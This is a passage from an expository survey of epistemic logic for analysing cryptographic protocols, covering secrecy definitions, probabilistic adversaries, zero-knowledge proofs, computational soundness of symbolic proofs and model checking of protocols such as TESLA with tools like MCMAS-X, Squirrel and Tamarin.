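Total secrecy is too strict for almost any real system, partly because Alice's local state includes the ciphertext she sent, which Eve has intercepted. An analyst can instead require secrecy for only part of that state, given by a function f of it, such as Alice's vote. Alice maintains total f-secrecy if every local state of Eve is compatible with every value of f. The one-time pad achieves this for a vote that Alice chooses before the run begins. RSA does not, because the ciphertext 2790 is compatible only with the message 65.

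Another problem is that if everyone can see a clock, Eve can rule out all the states that Alice has only at other times. Halpern and O'Neill offer two definitions that avoid this. Synchronous secrecy requires only that Eve's state be compatible with every state Alice could have at that same time. Run-based secrecy requires Eve to consider it possible that any given state of Alice's occurs at some time in the current run, past, present or future. If all agents know the time and never forget anything, the two definitions are equivalent.

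Eve may also be allowed some information from the start. In the card game, for example, she can see that Alice does not have card 6. The analyst can therefore specify which points Eve may rule out. Suppose she may rule out every deal in which she has a different card. The Seven Hands protocol still does not keep Alice's hand secret, because after the announcement Eve can also rule out hands such as 013. But it does keep secret whether Alice has any given one of the other six cards.

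The condition on knowledge is a set of formulas, so an analyst can limit it to the facts that matter or change the knowledge operator. Halpern and O'Neill suggest using algorithmic knowledge for adversaries with limited resources.

### Not knowing the message and learning nothing about it

These definitions are about possibility, so they miss some serious leaks. In Halpern and O'Neill's example, Bob types one of n equally likely strings, and the system displays it on Alice's screen. With a small probability ε, a cosmic ray hits the system during transmission, and Alice sees a random string instead. Whatever she sees, Bob may have typed any string, so by the definition of synchronous secrecy his input is secret. But the probability that he typed the string on her screen is

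1 − ((n − 1)/n)ε.

With 1,000 strings and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.99, although Alice does not implicitly know what Bob typed.

The probabilistic version of synchronous secrecy rules this out. It requires that, at any given time, the probability Eve assigns to each of Alice's possible states does not depend on Eve's own local state. If the agents' probabilities all come from one prior distribution, this means that Eve's and Alice's states at that time are statistically independent.

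Shannon's perfect secrecy is the same idea applied to a cipher. A cipher has perfect secrecy if, for every message M and ciphertext E,

P(M given E) = P(M).

Suppose Alice votes yes with probability 0.9 and uses the one-time pad. Eve intercepts a 1, which means either "yes" with key 1, with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, or "no" with key 0, with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The probability of "yes" is then 0.45/0.50 = 0.9, the same as before she intercepted it. Now suppose the key is biased, taking the value 1 with probability 0.8, and both votes are equally likely. Intercepting a 1 then raises Eve's probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.8, though she still considers both votes possible.

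The claim that Eve does not know the message is therefore weaker than the claim that she learns nothing about it. The first requires only that two messages remain possible. The second could mean that she learns no fact about the message or, more strictly, that no probability changes:

| What Alice wants to hide | Does Eve know it? | Does Eve learn any fact about it? | Do Eve's probabilities change? |
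|---|---|---|---|
| A vote, with a fair one-time pad | No | No | No |
| A vote, with an unfair key | No | No | Yes |
| Two votes, with one fair key | No | Yes, whether they are the same | Yes |
| Her hand, in the Seven Hands protocol | No | Yes, that it has exactly one of 0 and 5 | Yes |
| The number 65, with textbook RSA | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If Eve's probabilities do not change, she cannot have learned a fact either, because learning a fact would raise its probability to 1.

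An analyst often has no idea how likely Alice is to vote yes. Halpern and O'Neill then leave the vote without a probability, like the adversary's nonrandom choices in the last section. Eve gets no evidence about the vote if each possible observation has the same probability whichever way Alice votes. With a fair pad, she intercepts a 1 with probability 1/2 in either case. Shannon had proved that perfect secrecy is equivalent to a similar condition, that each ciphertext has the same probability whatever the message, so an analyst can check it without knowing how likely Alice is to vote yes.

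## Adversaries with limited computing time

Real attackers fall between a Dolev-Yao adversary, which never guesses a key, and an adversary with unlimited computing power, which can try them all. A real attacker can try some keys, perhaps billions a second, and might find the right one by chance. A model of such an attacker has to include probability and running time.

### Guessing keys at random

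*Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, by Halpern and Pucella, starts with an adversary that runs the Dolev-Yao algorithm and also picks r keys at random. The adversary tries to decrypt its messages with these keys and the ones it has collected. It has to guess the right key itself, whereas Lowe's guessing adversary only checks a guess that the query supplies.

Randomness complicates the definition of X_i. If Eve's algorithm might answer either "Yes" or "?" to has_E(17) in the same state, then X_E has_E(17) has no definite truth value. One could give every formula a probability instead of a truth value, but the probabilities of φ and ψ do not determine the probability of φ ∧ ψ. If both are one half, φ ∧ ψ has probability one half when ψ is φ and zero when ψ is ¬φ.

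Halpern and Pucella therefore make the coin tosses an input. Each agent i has a sequence v_i of heads and tails, and its algorithm's answer depends only on the formula, the state and v_i. A formula is now true or false at a pair (s, v), where s is a state and v contains every agent's sequence. X_i φ is true at (s, v) if agent i's algorithm answers "Yes" when it uses v_i. The probability of X_i φ at s is the total probability of the sequences that produce a "Yes".

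The agent does not know its sequence of coin tosses, so K_i φ now requires φ to be true for every sequence at every state the agent considers possible. An agent can therefore explicitly know a fact without implicitly knowing that it does. If Eve guesses the right key, X_E has_E(17) is true, but K_E X_E has_E(17) is false because she would have failed with other coin tosses. A reviewer of the paper suggested keeping the sequence fixed in the definition of K_i, which would suit an agent that knows its coin tosses.

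Random guessing also weakens what Alice can know about Eve. The formula K_A ¬X_E has_E(17) was true in the four-point system, but it is false if Eve guesses at random, because some sequence of tosses gives her k, however long the key is. Alice can know only that Eve is unlikely to succeed, which is written K_A (Pr(X_E has_E(17)) < ε) for some small number ε.

Halpern and Pucella prove a bound on these chances. Suppose Eve makes r guesses, there are N possible keys, and the messages she has intercepted use u different keys. Then

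Pr(X_E has_E(m)) < 1 − e^(−2ru/N).

The bound requires that all sequences of coin tosses are equally likely, that u is less than half of N, and that K_E X_E has_E(m) is false. The last condition excludes messages that Eve can read without guessing.

In the proof, a guess helps the adversary only if it matches one of the u keys in use. The probability that r independent guesses all miss is (1 − u/N)^r. Since ln(1 − x) is greater than −2x when x is between 0 and 1/2, this probability is greater than e^(−2ru/N), and the bound follows.

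A four-digit code has 10,000 possible keys. If Eve makes 1,000 guesses against a single key, the bound is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 0.18. Her true chance of success is 0.1 if all her guesses are different, and about 0.095 if she makes them independently, as the proof assumes, because some will then be repeats. The chance that at least one guess succeeds is also at most the sum of the separate chances, ru/N, which is 0.1 here. This simpler bound is tighter than the first whenever ru/N is below about 0.8.

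With 128-bit keys, N is about 3.4 × 10^38. If Eve made a billion guesses a second for 32 years, about 10^18 in all, the bound would still be about 6 × 10^−21.

These figures apply when Alice chose her key at random. If she chose a password, Eve does much better by trying the 1,000 most common ones than by trying 1,000 random strings. The algorithm also works only if Eve can recognise a successful decryption, which she cannot do with a one-time pad.

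As written, the algorithm also makes poor use of correct guesses, because it adds the guessed keys only after it has finished collecting keys from messages. If a guess opens a message that contains a second key, the algorithm never tries that second key on other messages. An analyst can correct this by adding the guesses to Eve's initial keys. The bound still holds, because its proof relies only on guesses being useless when they match no key in use.

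### Evidence from algorithms that make mistakes

The guessing adversary never wrongly claims to have found m inside a message, but many useful algorithms do make mistakes. In one of Halpern and Pucella's examples, Bob has a coin that is either fair or double-headed. When asked whether it is double-headed, his algorithm tosses it once and answers "Yes" for heads and "No" for tails. The answer is always "Yes" if the coin is double-headed, and "Yes" half the time if it is fair.

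If the algorithm answers "Yes", the probability that the coin is double-headed depends on how likely that was beforehand, which the example does not specify. If Bob drew the coin from a bag with equal numbers of both kinds, the probability is 2/3. If only one coin in 1,000 was double-headed, it is about 0.002.

Halpern and Pucella therefore measure what the answer contributes by its weight of evidence, which does not require a prior probability. The weight that an observation gives a hypothesis is the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true, divided by the sum of its probabilities under each of the hypotheses. For "Yes" and the double-headed coin, this is

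1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

A "No" gives the double-headed coin weight 0, which settles the matter. The weights for a given observation add up to 1, as probabilities do, but 2/3 is the probability that the coin is double-headed only if the two hypotheses were equally likely at the start. In general, a weight w and a prior probability p give the probability

wp / (wp + (1 − w)(1 − p)).

The same calculation applies to a program that looks for intruders in a computer system. An algorithm is (α, β)-reliable for φ if it answers "Yes" with probability at least α when φ is true and at most β when φ is false. Unless the agent implicitly knows that φ is false, a "Yes" then gives φ a weight of at least α/(α + β). With a (0.999, 0.001)-reliable detector, an alarm gives the presence of an intruder a weight of at least 0.999. If one session in 100 belongs to an intruder, an alarm is right at least about 91%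 of the time. If one session in 100,000 does, this lower bound drops to about 1%.

Rabin's test for prime numbers, from 1980, is another algorithm of this kind. To test a number n, it picks a random number a below n and does a quick calculation with the two. A prime n passes for every a, while a composite n fails for at least half of them. A failure therefore proves that n is composite, and a pass gives "n is prime" a weight of at least 2/3. A composite number has less than one chance in a million of passing 20 independent rounds, so passing all 20 gives "n is prime" a weight above 0.999999.

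The possible-worlds model again causes a problem here because Alice, who has n, implicitly knows whether it is prime. The definition therefore gives the truth full weight whatever the test answers. Halpern and Pucella add impossible worlds, so that Alice considers one world where n is prime and others where it is composite, which differ in how many choices reveal that it is composite. A "Yes" then gives a weight of at least 2/3 to n being prime, as it should.

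### From one algorithm to every fast one

Eve may have a better algorithm than the one an analyst has studied, so cryptographers try to prove security against every algorithm that runs in polynomial time, including randomized ones. Halpern and Pucella suggest a way to express this with K_i and X_i. The analyst includes Eve's algorithm in Eve's local state, and the system contains the protocol's runs under each algorithm in the class. Alice cannot see which algorithm Eve uses, so K_A ¬X_E has_E(m) is true only if every algorithm in the class fails.

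Taken literally, this condition is too strong. For every key, some very fast algorithm has that key written into it and succeeds in the runs where Alice chooses that key. Polynomial time also means little for a single key length, because it describes how running time grows with key length. A search through all 128-bit keys takes a fixed number of steps, however large, so some polynomial bound covers it.

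Cryptographers avoid both problems by letting the key length n vary. One algorithm has to work for every n, Alice chooses her key at random, and the algorithm's chance of success must be negligible. A quantity is negligible if, for every k, it is smaller than 1/n^k once n is large enough. An Eve who tries n³ keys succeeds with probability at most n³/2^n, which is nearly 1% for 20-bit keys and about 6 × 10^−33 for 128-bit keys. In the logic, Alice knows for each algorithm that its probability of establishing has_E(m) is below some negligible bound, which may differ from one algorithm to another.

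Nobody has proved that any public-key cipher is secure in this sense. Such a proof would imply that P ≠ NP, which is still unproved. Cryptographers instead prove that a cipher is secure if a particular problem, such as factoring, is hard.

Yoram Moses had already defined knowledge for a class of algorithms in 1988. Halpern and Pucella explain that, under his definition, an agent knows something if some algorithm in the class, such as the polynomial-time algorithms, could compute that knowledge. The algorithm has to give the right answers throughout the system, not just at one point. The definition is cautious because the algorithm only has to exist, and the agent need not have it. If a fast way to factor large numbers exists but nobody has found it, Eve already knows the factors of N in Moses's sense, although X_E stays false until someone gives her the method.

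Ho (2001), in *Resource-Bounded Reasoning about Knowledge*, adds a time bound to the knowledge operator. K_i^t φ means that agent i, if asked about φ, can reliably derive it within t units of time. The agent must be able to pick a suitable procedure, so it is not enough that one exists. Explicit knowledge is the case t = 0. Ho also has a formula for implicit knowledge, which is the ability to derive φ in some finite time. This differs from K_i, which requires no procedure.

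Time limits of this kind can describe a single attack on a single key, but they go out of date as computers and methods improve. A faster factoring method, for example, would change what adversaries can compute but not what a public key determines.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Polynomial-time knowledge has been most useful for analysing zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without giving them any other information. Wang (2020), in *Zero-Knowledge and An Epistemic Characterization of it*, contrasts them with ordinary proofs. One can prove that 26,781 is not prime by showing that it equals 113 × 237, but the listener then learns a factorisation too.

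Wang's main example concerns graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) joined by lines. Suppose that graphs G0 and G1 have the same vertices, and that Alice has a relabelling f of the vertices that turns G0 into G1. She wants to convince Bob that such a relabelling exists without showing it to him. They repeat the following round many times:

1. Alice picks a random relabelling h, applies it to G1 and sends Bob the resulting graph, H.
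2. Bob tosses a coin and sends Alice 0 or 1.
3. If Bob sent 1, Alice sends h. If he sent 0, she sends g, which is f followed by h.
4. Bob checks that h turns G1 into H, or that g turns G0 into H.

For example, let G0 be the path 1–2–3–4 and G1 the path 2–4–1–3, so f maps 1, 2, 3, 4 to 2, 4, 1, 3. If h swaps 2 and 3, H is the path 3–4–1–2. If Bob sends 1, he gets h, which turns G1 into H. If he sends 0, he gets g, which maps 1, 2, 3, 4 to 3, 4, 1, 2 and turns G0 into H. Either answer alone is a random relabelling, but both together would give him f, so Alice must never answer both challenges for the same H. Anyone can find f for graphs this small, and the protocol is of interest only when f is hard to find.

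If no relabelling turned G0 into G1, H could not match both graphs, so Alice would fail each round with probability at least 1/2. She would pass all n rounds with probability at most 1/2^n.

Bob learns nothing else because he could have produced a record of the conversation by himself. He tosses a coin to choose G0 or G1, randomly relabels that graph, and calls the result H. He then decides which challenge he would have sent on seeing H. If the challenge names the graph he started from, his relabelling is the right answer and he keeps the round. Otherwise he discards the round and tries again. He needs two attempts per round on average, and the records have exactly the same probabilities as real ones. A real conversation still convinces him, because Alice had to commit to H before she saw his challenge.

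Implicit knowledge does not capture what Bob learns from the protocol. The two graphs determine whether a relabelling exists and what all the possible relabellings are. Bob has both graphs, so he implicitly knows these facts before Alice sends anything. The protocol gives him strong evidence that a relabelling exists but does not help him compute one.

Cryptographers define zero knowledge by generalising Bob's trick. For every polynomial-time strategy the verifier might use, including dishonest ones, there must be a polynomial-time simulator that produces records without the prover. In computational zero knowledge, no polynomial-time test can tell these records from real ones with more than a negligible advantage. In perfect zero knowledge, which the graph protocol achieves, real and simulated records have the same probability distribution. Pucella points out that the usual way to protect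 a secret is to make sure that the agent considers many states possible, whereas zero knowledge compares real conversations with simulated ones.

Halpern, Moses and Tuttle (1988) applied Moses's notion to such protocols in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Zero Knowledge (Preliminary Report)*, calling it "practical knowledge". They left open whether some formula about knowledge holds exactly when a proof is zero knowledge. Halpern, Pass and Raman (2009) gave such a formula in *An epistemic characterization of zero knowledge*.

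Their formula treats knowing a fact about the start of the run as being able to produce a witness for it. A witness for "G0 can be turned into G1" is a suitable relabelling. The system contains the protocol's runs with every polynomial-time verifier. It is *relation hiding* if the following holds for every kind of witness that a polynomial-time algorithm can check:

If the verifier knows at the start that it will later be able to produce a witness with probability λ, then it can already produce one with probability λ − ε, where ε is negligible.

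Wang outlines why a proof is computational zero knowledge exactly when its system is relation hiding. If a simulator exists, the verifier can run it at the start and apply to the simulated record any method that would have found a witness from a real one. For the converse, Wang chooses a relation whose witnesses the verifier can produce after the conversation. Relation hiding guarantees that the verifier could also produce them beforehand, which gives a simulator. Variants of the formula cover concurrent proofs and proofs that the prover has a witness.

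The 2009 theorem covers part of the relationship between zero knowledge and classical epistemic logic, although its formula needs probabilities and algorithms as well as possible worlds. In 2013, Pucella still described that relationship as essentially unexplored.

*A logic of interactive proofs* (2021) uses a simpler condition, that the verifier probably can't compute the prover's secret. This follows from zero knowledge but is weaker. If Alice told Bob where f sends half of the vertices, he might still be unable to compute the rest, so the condition could hold even though he had learned a great deal.

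Other work changes how much computation the simulator may do. A polynomial-time simulator can take far longer than the verifier it imitates, so a verifier that runs for n steps might gain something from the conversation that it would need n⁵ steps to compute alone. *A precise computational approach to knowledge* (Pass, 2006) rules this out by bounding what a player gains in terms of the computation the player actually performed.

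*A proof complexity perspective on effectively zero-knowledge proofs* (2026) studies proofs that may have no simulator. The only requirement is that a chosen system of axioms, T, has no short proof that a simulator does not exist. Suppose T has short proofs that a simulator's existence would imply certain statements, and a short refutation of any of these statements that is false. Then all but finitely many of the statements are true, even if no simulator exists. If one were false, its refutation and the implication would together give a short proof in T that there is no simulator.

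### When a symbolic proof is enough

A proof about every polynomial-time adversary has to track probabilities and cover algorithms nobody has thought of. Symbolic proofs are much simpler. Martín Abadi and Phillip Rogaway proved in *Reconciling Two Views of Cryptography* (2002) that, under certain conditions, a symbolic proof also establishes secrecy against polynomial-time adversaries.

They consider expressions built from bits and keys by joining and shared-key encryption. To see what an expression reveals, one collects all the keys that an eavesdropper can extract and replaces every ciphertext that these keys cannot open with a blank, □. Two expressions are equivalent if the results are the same, apart from the names of the keys:

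| First expression | Second expression | After blanking | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0}_k | {1}_k | □ and □ | Yes |
| {0}_k · k | {1}_k · k | {0}_k · k and {1}_k · k | No |
| {0}_k · {0}_k | {0}_k · {1}_k | □ · □ and □ · □ | Yes |
| {0}_k · {0}_k | {0}_k · {0}_k′ | □ · □ and □ · □ | Yes |

For each key length, an expression also defines a probability distribution over bit strings, which is its computational meaning. To sample from this distribution, one generates the keys at random and uses fresh randomness for each encryption. Abadi and Rogaway proved that if two expressions are equivalent, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell their distributions apart with more than a negligible advantage.

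The theorem needs a cipher strong enough to hide several things. The third row of the table requires it to hide whether two ciphertexts contain the same message, which no deterministic cipher does. The fourth row requires it to hide whether two ciphertexts use the same key. Since □ can stand for a message of any size, the cipher must also hide the message's length. Real ciphers usually reveal roughly how long a message is, and later versions of the theorem allow for this by labelling the blanks with lengths.

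The other condition is that the expressions contain no encryption cycles. The simplest cycle is a key encrypted with itself, {k}_k, and another is {k1}_k2 together with {k2}_k1. The usual definition of a secure cipher covers only messages that an adversary could choose without the key, so it does not cover these cases. One can change a secure cipher so that it outputs its own key unencrypted when given that key as the message. An adversary would have to guess the key to notice the change, so the cipher still meets the definition. But {k}_k reveals k, although the symbolic model treats it as a blank. Halpern and Pucella mention encryption cycles among the features that can break a protocol that is secure against a Dolev-Yao adversary.

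The state s1 from the discussion of deduction rules shows how the proof works. With shared keys, the adversary there holds {m}_k1 and {k1}_k2. The key k2 appears only as an encryption key, so if the cipher is secure, we can replace {k1}_k2 with an encryption of zeros without any polynomial-time adversary noticing. Now k1 also appears only as an encryption key, so we can replace {m}_k1 in the same way, which leaves nothing that depends on m. An adversary who could distinguish the final pair from the original could detect one of the two replacements, and so could break the cipher. If the messages were {k1}_k2 and {k2}_k1, we could not make either replacement first, because each key would also appear inside an encrypted message.

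The converse of the theorem can fail. Suppose Eve has the key k1 and a ciphertext that is either {k2}_k1 or {k2}_k3. In the symbolic model she can tell which it is, because k1 decrypts only the first. She cannot tell if the cipher is one where decrypting any ciphertext with any key gives a plausible-looking key. Daniele Micciancio and Bogdan Warinschi proved a converse in 2004 for ciphers that let Eve recognise when she has used the wrong key.

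Abadi and Rogaway's theorem covers only eavesdroppers. *Soundness of Formal Encryption in the Presence of Active Adversaries* (Micciancio and Warinschi, 2004) extends the idea to adversaries who send messages. If a protocol uses a public-key cipher that remains secure even when the adversary can have other ciphertexts decrypted, then nearly every run with a polynomial-time adversary corresponds to a run with a Dolev-Yao adversary. So if a real attack succeeds with more than negligible probability, a symbolic attack exists too.

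Researchers have to prove results like these again for each new cryptographic operation, and the results are difficult or impossible to prove for some operations. Michael Backes and Birgit Pfitzmann showed in 2005 that a strong form of this correspondence is impossible for exclusive-or when the adversary is active.

### Listing what an adversary cannot do

*Towards Unconditional Soundness* (Gergei Bana and Hubert Comon-Lundh, 2012) introduces a *computationally complete symbolic attacker*, which can do anything that the axioms do not rule out. A Dolev-Yao adversary, by contrast, can do only what its rules allow, so an analyst who leaves out a rule may wrongly conclude that an insecure protocol is secure. Each of Bana and Comon-Lundh's axioms states a limit on all polynomial-time adversaries, given some assumption about the cryptography. An analyst who leaves out an axiom may fail to prove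 that a secure protocol is secure, but will not reach a false conclusion.

In their 2014 version, formulas have the form u ~ v, where u and v are lists of messages. The formula means that no polynomial-time adversary can tell u from v with more than a negligible advantage. A message that the adversary sends appears as an unspecified function of everything it has seen so far. The axioms include the following:

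- if u ~ v, then applying the same polynomial-time function to both sides preserves the relation;
- if n is a random value as long as t, and n occurs in neither u nor t, then u, t ⊕ n ~ u, n.

The second axiom describes the one-time pad. If Alice encrypts her vote with a fresh key bit k, the axiom gives yes ⊕ k ~ k and no ⊕ k ~ k, so yes ⊕ k ~ no ⊕ k. If she uses k for two votes, the axiom no longer applies to either ciphertext, because k also occurs in the other one. The proof fails, as it should, because Eve can tell whether the votes are the same.

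The Squirrel prover is a program for constructing such proofs. David Baelde, Stéphanie Delaune, Charlie Jacomme, Adrien Koutsos and Solène Moreau presented it in *An Interactive Prover for Protocol Verification in the Computational Model* (2021). The user describes a protocol and guides the proof, and Squirrel checks every step. One of its rules covers keyed hashes, short codes that only someone with the key can compute. Under this rule, if an agent accepts a code made with a secret key, an agent with the key must already have hashed the message it authenticates.

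Bana and Comon-Lundh's formulas describe a protocol with a fixed number of steps, so each number of sessions needs its own proof. Squirrel adds variables for moments in the protocol's execution, so one proof covers any number of sessions. But the original version guarantees security only when the number of sessions stays fixed as the key length grows.

Suppose that, in a variant of Duck-Duck-Goose, Alice reveals a different bit of her n-bit key in each session. After ten sessions, or any other fixed number, Eve's chance of guessing the remaining bits is negligible. But a polynomial-time adversary has time to watch n sessions, after which she has the whole key.

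Later work removes this limitation and extends the method to other adversaries. Cas Cremers, Caroline Fontaine and Charlie Jacomme (2022) adapted the logic and the prover to attackers with quantum computers. Some of the original rules do not hold against these attackers, partly because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so a proof cannot always run the same attacker twice from the same point. In *A Probabilistic Logic for Concrete Security* (2024), Baelde, Koutsos and three colleagues added explicit bounds on the adversary's advantage. Analysts can use these bounds to see how the risk grows with the number of sessions and check whether it remains acceptable for the key length in use.

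## Checking protocols by machine

Squirrel checks proofs that a person guides, but analysts would often rather give a program a protocol and a formula and let it search for a proof or an attack by itself. How well this works depends largely on the formula, and formulas about knowledge are among the hardest to check.

### One run at a time

A safety property requires that no execution reach a bad state. Pucella points out that a program can check such a property by examining each execution on its own, but to check a knowledge property, it has to examine each execution in the context of all the others.

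Secrecy, meaning that Eve never explicitly possesses m, is a safety property. A state is bad if Eve's algorithm returns "Yes" for has_E(m), which the program can check from her local state alone.

Implicit knowledge depends on which other runs are possible. The one-time pad hides a "yes" sent with key 1 from Eve only because another run, with a "no" and key 0, produces the same ciphertext. If a fault kept Alice's program from generating key 0, that other run would be impossible and Eve would know the vote, even though the run with the "yes" would be unchanged.

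A program that checks safety can stop at the first bad state, but one that checks knowledge generally has to work out every reachable state before it can evaluate K_E. Many tools also simplify a protocol by allowing some runs that could not really happen. This works for safety, because if no run in the larger set reaches a bad state, no real run does either. But it can give the wrong answer about knowledge, because one of the extra runs may be the only reason Eve seems not to know the vote.

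Some formulas with K, however, are no harder to check than safety properties. If φ depends only on Bob's local state, as "Bob has accepted a message" does, then φ ⇒ K_B ψ is true at every point of a system exactly when φ ⇒ ψ is. When φ ⇒ ψ is true everywhere and φ is true at one point, both φ and ψ are true wherever Bob has the same local state, so Bob knows ψ. A program can therefore leave out K_B and check φ ⇒ ψ one run at a time.

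The two formulas can still differ at individual points, as they do for Bob's nonce after an honest Needham-Schroeder session. Ramanujam and Suresh also use this example in *Deciding knowledge properties of security protocols*. The protocol as a whole fails both checks, though, because its runs include Lowe's attack.

Formulas such as ¬K_E φ, which mean that Eve is ignorant of something, do not simplify in this way.

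### TESLA and a checker for both kinds of knowledge

In *A complete and decidable security-specialised logic*, Lomuscio and Woźna (2006) applied a logic with both K_i and X_i to TESLA, a protocol for broadcasting a stream of packets over an unreliable channel. To let receivers check that each packet comes from the real sender, the sender attaches a message authentication code (MAC), a short code computed from the packet and a secret key. Any receiver who had the key from the start could forge packets, so the sender reveals each key only after sending the packet it protects.

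The sender S first signs a commitment f(k1), where f is a function that nobody can invert. Packet i then contains:

- the message t_i;
- the commitment f(k_{i+1}) to the next key;
- the previous key k_{i−1} (from packet 2 on);
- a MAC of all this, computed with k_i.

When packet 1 arrives, the receiver R can read t1 but cannot yet check where it came from. Packet 2 reveals k1. R applies f to k1, compares the result with the signed commitment, and recomputes the MAC of packet 1. If both match, R accepts t1 and can also trust the commitment to k2.

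The scheme depends on timing, because anyone who sees packet 2 before the receiver gets packet 1 can use the key k1 it reveals to forge packet 1. The sender therefore follows a fixed schedule that the receiver knows. In this variant of TESLA, the receiver cannot authenticate any more packets once one is lost.

Lomuscio and Woźna define X_i using awareness sets, as Fagin and Halpern do. They add an operator D_i, read as "agent i may deduce". D_i φ is true if, in some possible future, agent i implicitly knows φ until it knows φ explicitly.

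They checked their formulas by hand. In *Verification of the TESLA protocol in MCMAS-X*, Lomuscio, Raimondi and Woźna (2007) then automated the work with MCMAS-X, an extension of the model checker MCMAS. A model checker is a program that tests whether a formula is true throughout a system. The user lists each agent's local states, the actions it may take in each state and their effects, and the facts it is aware of in each state. The user also supplies the initial states and the formulas to check.

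MCMAS-X computes the set of states where a formula is true, starting with its smallest parts:

- For K_R φ, it finds the states where φ is false, adds every reachable state in which R has the same local state as in one of them, and keeps the reachable states that are left.
- For X_R φ, it keeps only those of these states where φ is in R's awareness set.
- For D_R φ, it starts with the states where X_R φ is true. It then adds states where K_R φ is true and one step leads into the set, until the set stops growing.

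A formula passes if the set of states where it is true includes every reachable state. The program stores these sets as binary decision diagrams, a compressed format that avoids listing the states one by one.

The table lists the seven formulas that Lomuscio and colleagues checked. has_R(t_i) means that R has received the packets it needs to check t_i, σ_i means that S sent packets i−1, i and i+1, and I is the intruder. AG means "at every point of every possible future", and EF means "at some point of some possible future".

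| | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | has_R(t_i) ⇒ σ_i | R accepts only messages that S sent |
| 2 | has_R(t_i) ⇒ K_R σ_i | R accepts only messages that it knows S sent |
| 3 | AG(has_R(t_i) ⇒ K_R σ_i) | Formula 2 always holds |
| 4 | K_S EF(sent_S(P_i) ∧ ¬received_R(P_i)) | S knows that a packet it sends may not arrive |
| 5 | faked_I(P_i) ⇒ D_R faked_I(P_i) | If I fakes a packet, R may deduce this |
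| 6 | (three packets received, t_i not accepted) ⇒ … | R then knows that S did not send all three, and may deduce that one is fake |
| 7 | AG(dropped_I(P_i) ⇒ D_R dropped_I(P_i)) | If I drops a packet, R may deduce this |

MCMAS-X found all seven true in every model tested, from 5 packets to 320. On a laptop with 2 GB of memory, the check took 2 seconds for 5 packets, 38 for 100 and 190 for 320. With 200 packets, the three agents have 403, 808 and 804 local states, which gives about 260 million combinations. Very few of these are reachable, because packets go out in order and the intruder has only a few options for each one. The encoding, which also covers actions and next states, has 85 binary variables, or about 4 × 10^25 possible assignments.

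The first three formulas are equivalent as claims about the whole protocol, because has_R(t_i) depends only on R's local state, so the shortcut described above applies. Lomuscio and Woźna nevertheless call formula 2 much stronger than formula 1. They also note that formula 1 needs no epistemic logic, and Broadfoot and Lowe had already analysed TESLA without any in *Analysing a Stream Authentication Protocol Using Model Checking*.

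Formulas 5 to 7 use explicit knowledge, but the published definitions do not support the reported result. The receiver is aware that a packet is fake only in the local state "stop". It enters this state whether the intruder faked a packet or dropped one, and the state keeps no record of which happened. A stopped receiver therefore does not implicitly know that any particular packet was fake, so it cannot know this explicitly. Formula 5 can then be true only if no packet ever counts as faked. Formulas 6 and 7 have similar problems. A modeller could avoid these problems by letting the receiver remember its last packets after it stops.

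MCMAS-X does not check awareness sets for consistency, so it cannot warn a modeller about such a mismatch. The intruder's awareness sets are also empty in this model, although Lomuscio and Woźna had defined suitable ones for a Dolev-Yao adversary. The intruder's abilities come entirely from hand-written rules, so the study does not show how a checker would use explicit knowledge to describe an attacker.

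### What has to be bounded

The TESLA model is finite because the user fixes the number of packets. Most protocols allow any number of sessions, each with fresh nonces, so they have infinitely many states. Ramanujam and Suresh studied when a program can still check knowledge formulas. In their logic, "A has x" means that agent A can derive x with the Dolev-Yao rules, so it expresses explicit possession. The logic also has K_A and operators for past and future. For example, an analyst can write that whenever A sends B a secret m, K_A ¬(I has m) is true.

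No algorithm can decide, for every protocol, whether such formulas hold. Allowing either unlimited nonces or unlimited message lengths is enough to make the problem undecidable.

Fixing a finite list of nonces is not a satisfactory way to avoid undecidability, as Ramanujam and Suresh explain in *Challenges for decidable epistemic logics from security protocols*. If K_A covers only runs that use the listed nonces, every agent knows the list. With two nonces on it, an agent who has seen one knows what the next fresh nonce will be. If K_A covers all runs, the problem is undecidable again. A program may have to search through runs with any number of new nonces even to decide whether Alice considers it possible that the intruder has m. Their earlier paper states a decidability result for a fixed list, but its proof considers only runs that use the list.

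Their solution is to limit how many nonces a run may contain, but not which ones. Agents still choose from an infinite supply, so there are infinitely many runs. But the names of nonces that an agent has not seen make no difference to what it knows. Suppose Alice has seen n1 and n2, and considers possible a run in which Bob also uses n7. If we replace n7 with n9 throughout, we get another run that she considers possible, and the two runs agree on every formula that mentions neither n7 nor n9. One run with a placeholder can therefore represent both.

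If a run may contain up to b nonces, b placeholders are enough for a formula with a single K. A formula such as K_A K_B φ needs a second set, because Bob may have seen a nonce that is only a placeholder from Alice's point of view. When K is nested d levels deep, about b × d placeholders are enough. This leaves finitely many runs, so a program can generate them all and test the formula. This takes time exponential in a polynomial of n × b × d, where n is the size of the protocol's description.

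The result also assumes that agents may substitute one nonce for another but not a longer message for a nonce, which limits message length. The earlier paper lifts this restriction for protocols that attach a distinct label to each kind of encrypted message. The logic treats all unreadable ciphertexts as identical blanks, so it does not capture Eve's test in the yes-or-no vote. The limit on nonces also limits the number of sessions, so the procedure can miss an attack that needs more sessions. Without that limit, secrecy is still decidable for some classes of protocols, but Ramanujam and Suresh left open whether their full logic is decidable.

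### What ProVerif, Tamarin and DeepSec check

The most widely used tools for symbolic analysis have no operator K_i. *Understanding the Usability of Cryptographic Verification Tools* (2026) describes their task as reasoning about which terms an adversary can derive from what it has at the start and the messages it observes. ProVerif automatically analyses protocols written as interacting programs. Tamarin describes a protocol by rules that replace some facts about the current state with others, and the user can guide a proof when the automatic search does not find one. Tamarin sets no limit on the number of agents, sessions or messages (*Less Effort, Shorter Proofs*, 2026). When a property does not hold, it returns an attack trace (*PRA-TLS*, 2026). The general problem is undecidable, so a search may never end.

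*Symbolic verification of Apple's Find My location-tracking protocol* (Sundararajan and Rithwik, 2025) contains a typical secrecy claim. A lost device broadcasts a public key that changes every 15 minutes, nearby Apple devices use it to encrypt their location, and only the owner can decrypt the reports. One lemma, a safety property, is that the attacker never has the device's original private key d0 unless someone reveals it. The attacker's having d0 is written K(d0) in Tamarin. Despite the letter K, this corresponds to X_E has_E(d0), because it means that the attacker can derive d0.

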